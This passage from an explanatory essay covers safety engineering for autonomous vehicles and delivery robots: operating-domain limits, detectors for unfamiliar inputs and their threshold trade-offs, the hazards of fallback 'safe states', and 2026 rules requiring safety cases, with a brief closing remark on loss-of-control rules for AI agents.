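If a company cannot make its robot cross streets safely, it can forbid the robot to cross them. Narrowing the operational design domain removes whole groups of combinations, including some that nobody has thought of, but makes the robot less useful. For example, the company could limit the delivery robot to crossings where the light stays green for at least 30 seconds, which would allow for the operator's 15-second reply.

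*When and How Severely* (2026) tested how much sensor noise a driving model could tolerate in six scenarios. A single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them, so the paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario. It also argues that limits should account for the size of individual errors as well as the average error. Two disturbances can cause the same average error in the car's path, but one may be much more dangerous because it causes more large errors. The paper leaves open how much risk of a severe error society should accept.

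Operating limits help only if the system can detect when it has reached them. The National Academies describe a detector for a car restricted to freeways in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning shows which road the car is on, but the car may rely on a learned vision system to recognise fog, and that system will sometimes be wrong. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, suggest designing for a slightly wider operating domain than the one expected in use, so that performance does not collapse at the edge. They add that the edge can be hard to detect and that checking whether engineers have defined a domain correctly is an open research problem.

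The training data may also fail to cover some conditions inside the domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the car's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have had too few training examples for the network to learn it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign because of how engineers trained it. A check on the car's location would catch none of these problems, so engineers need a way to detect inputs that the network has not learned to handle.

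### A score for unfamiliar inputs

Such a detector gives each input a score for how unusual it is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A simple version describes each image by several numbers, called features, and finds the one furthest from its usual value. If x is the value of a feature, μ its average in the training data and σ its standard deviation, the score is:

s = the largest value of |x − μ| / σ among the features

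To choose the threshold, engineers run the detector on familiar images that they kept out of training. If 1 per cent of those images score above 3, a threshold of 3 will cause false alarms on about 1 per cent of familiar scenes. Raising it reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar scenes through. The table shows the effect with invented error rates for a robot that meets 100,000 scenes, of which 100 are unfamiliar:

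| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms | Unfamiliar scenes detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 20% | 4,995 | 80 |
| Medium | 1% | 40% | 999 | 60 |
| High | 0.1% | 65% | 100 | 35 |

Most alarms are false at every threshold because familiar scenes are much more common than unfamiliar ones. At the medium threshold, 94 per cent of alarms are false.

This score is particularly bad at recognising new combinations of familiar values. In the imaginary pedestrian dataset, 15 per cent of the images showed night, 15 per cent showed rain and none showed both. If night and rain are each coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, each feature has an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.36. A clear night and a rainy day both score 0.85/0.36, or about 2.4. A rainy night gets the same score, because neither feature is further from its average than in those cases.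 A threshold low enough to catch it would also raise an alarm for all 30,000 familiar images taken at night or in rain.

A better score is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how the features vary together. It is about 3.7 for the rainy night and 2.4 for both the clear night and the rainy day, so a threshold of 3 would detect the new combination without any false alarms. Real images are much less tidy, and the method works only if the detector's features record both darkness and rain.

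Run-time detectors may miss unfamiliar conditions. The National Academies explain that a network trained to classify images learns only the features it needs to separate the classes. A detector that uses the same features shares the network's weaknesses. If the network has learned to ignore rain, the detector will not distinguish a rainy night from a clear one. Training on more varied data helps, but cannot guarantee that the data vary in every way that later turns out to matter.

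A detector's performance is also hard to measure. Engineers can leave some kinds of object out of training and test whether the detector notices them, but the result applies to future surprises only if they resemble the objects left out. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this resemblance before deployment. A benchmark score therefore shows how well a detector handles the kinds of novelty in the benchmark, but is much less informative about combinations that nobody thought to include.

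### When stopping is dangerous

An alarm is useful only if the system can do something safer in response. The usual response is to enter a *safe state*, a condition such as standing still in which the system should do no harm. The system can also act more cautiously without stopping at once. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and approach for a better view, turn up its headlights at night, and leave plenty of room if the object might move.

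Whether a state is safe depends on the other conditions. The delivery robot can usually stop on a pavement without harm, but stopping in the road is the hazard its designers wanted to avoid. Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, but Cruise's car did it with a woman underneath. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem with a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its thrust reversers, which help to slow an aircraft on the runway, would not deploy unless switches detected weight on the wheels, which prevented reverse thrust in the air. But after a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to work and raised the engine power to stop faster. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment.

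A fallback therefore needs its own tests, run under combinations of the conditions that might trigger it. For the robot, testers could vary where it is when the alarm sounds, how close the traffic is and whether the operator can answer. A better design might let the robot continue slowly to the nearest kerb if the path is clear.

The danger of stopping also affects where to set the detector's threshold. Moving from the medium to the low threshold in the table would catch 20 more unfamiliar scenes and cause 3,996 more false alarms. If every alarm makes the robot stop, the change is worthwhile only if missing an unfamiliar scene does, on average, at least 200 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. That may be true on a pavement but not in the middle of a road, so the robot might need a different threshold in each place.

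### What the rules require

Recent rules mostly ask developers for a *safety case*, an argument, supported by evidence, that their system is safe. According to the National Academies, the UL 4600 standard for autonomous products requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, covering design decisions, risk assessment, testing and safeguards. Developers must also update the safety case as the system changes. The standard's third edition, from 2023, added autonomous trucks.

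The United Nations forum that sets international vehicle rules took the same approach on 24 June 2026, when it adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must provide a safety case, run a safety management system, show that their tests are credible, and monitor vehicles in service. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July as the expected date for the regulation to enter into force, and lists the EU, the United States, China, Japan, Canada and the UK among its supporters. A parallel Global Technical Regulation went to the same session for a vote.

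*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says that the draft Global Technical Regulation relied on the safety case rather than a single performance threshold. This leaves manufacturers considerable discretion over scenario coverage. A manufacturer could offer combinatorial coverage as evidence, but would have to explain why it had chosen those factors and why testing them in pairs or triples was enough. This avoids rewarding a high coverage figure for a poor list of factors, but it depends heavily on whether the safety case's examiners notice what the list leaves out.

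Monitoring can reveal some of what the analysis missed. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that the draft required manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences and to fit vehicles with data recorders. Such reports identify previously unknown scenarios, though often only after something has gone wrong. Recording near misses and unusual stops as well would provide earlier warnings.

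UN Regulation No. 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules. The invented delivery robot would probably fall outside it. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that UN experts have concluded that delivery robots may need their own category.

For software agents, the rules are less specific. California's SB 53 requires leading AI developers to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risk, including loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Carlucci and colleagues found that neither defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight, which makes it difficult to say what a test of an agent would have to cover.
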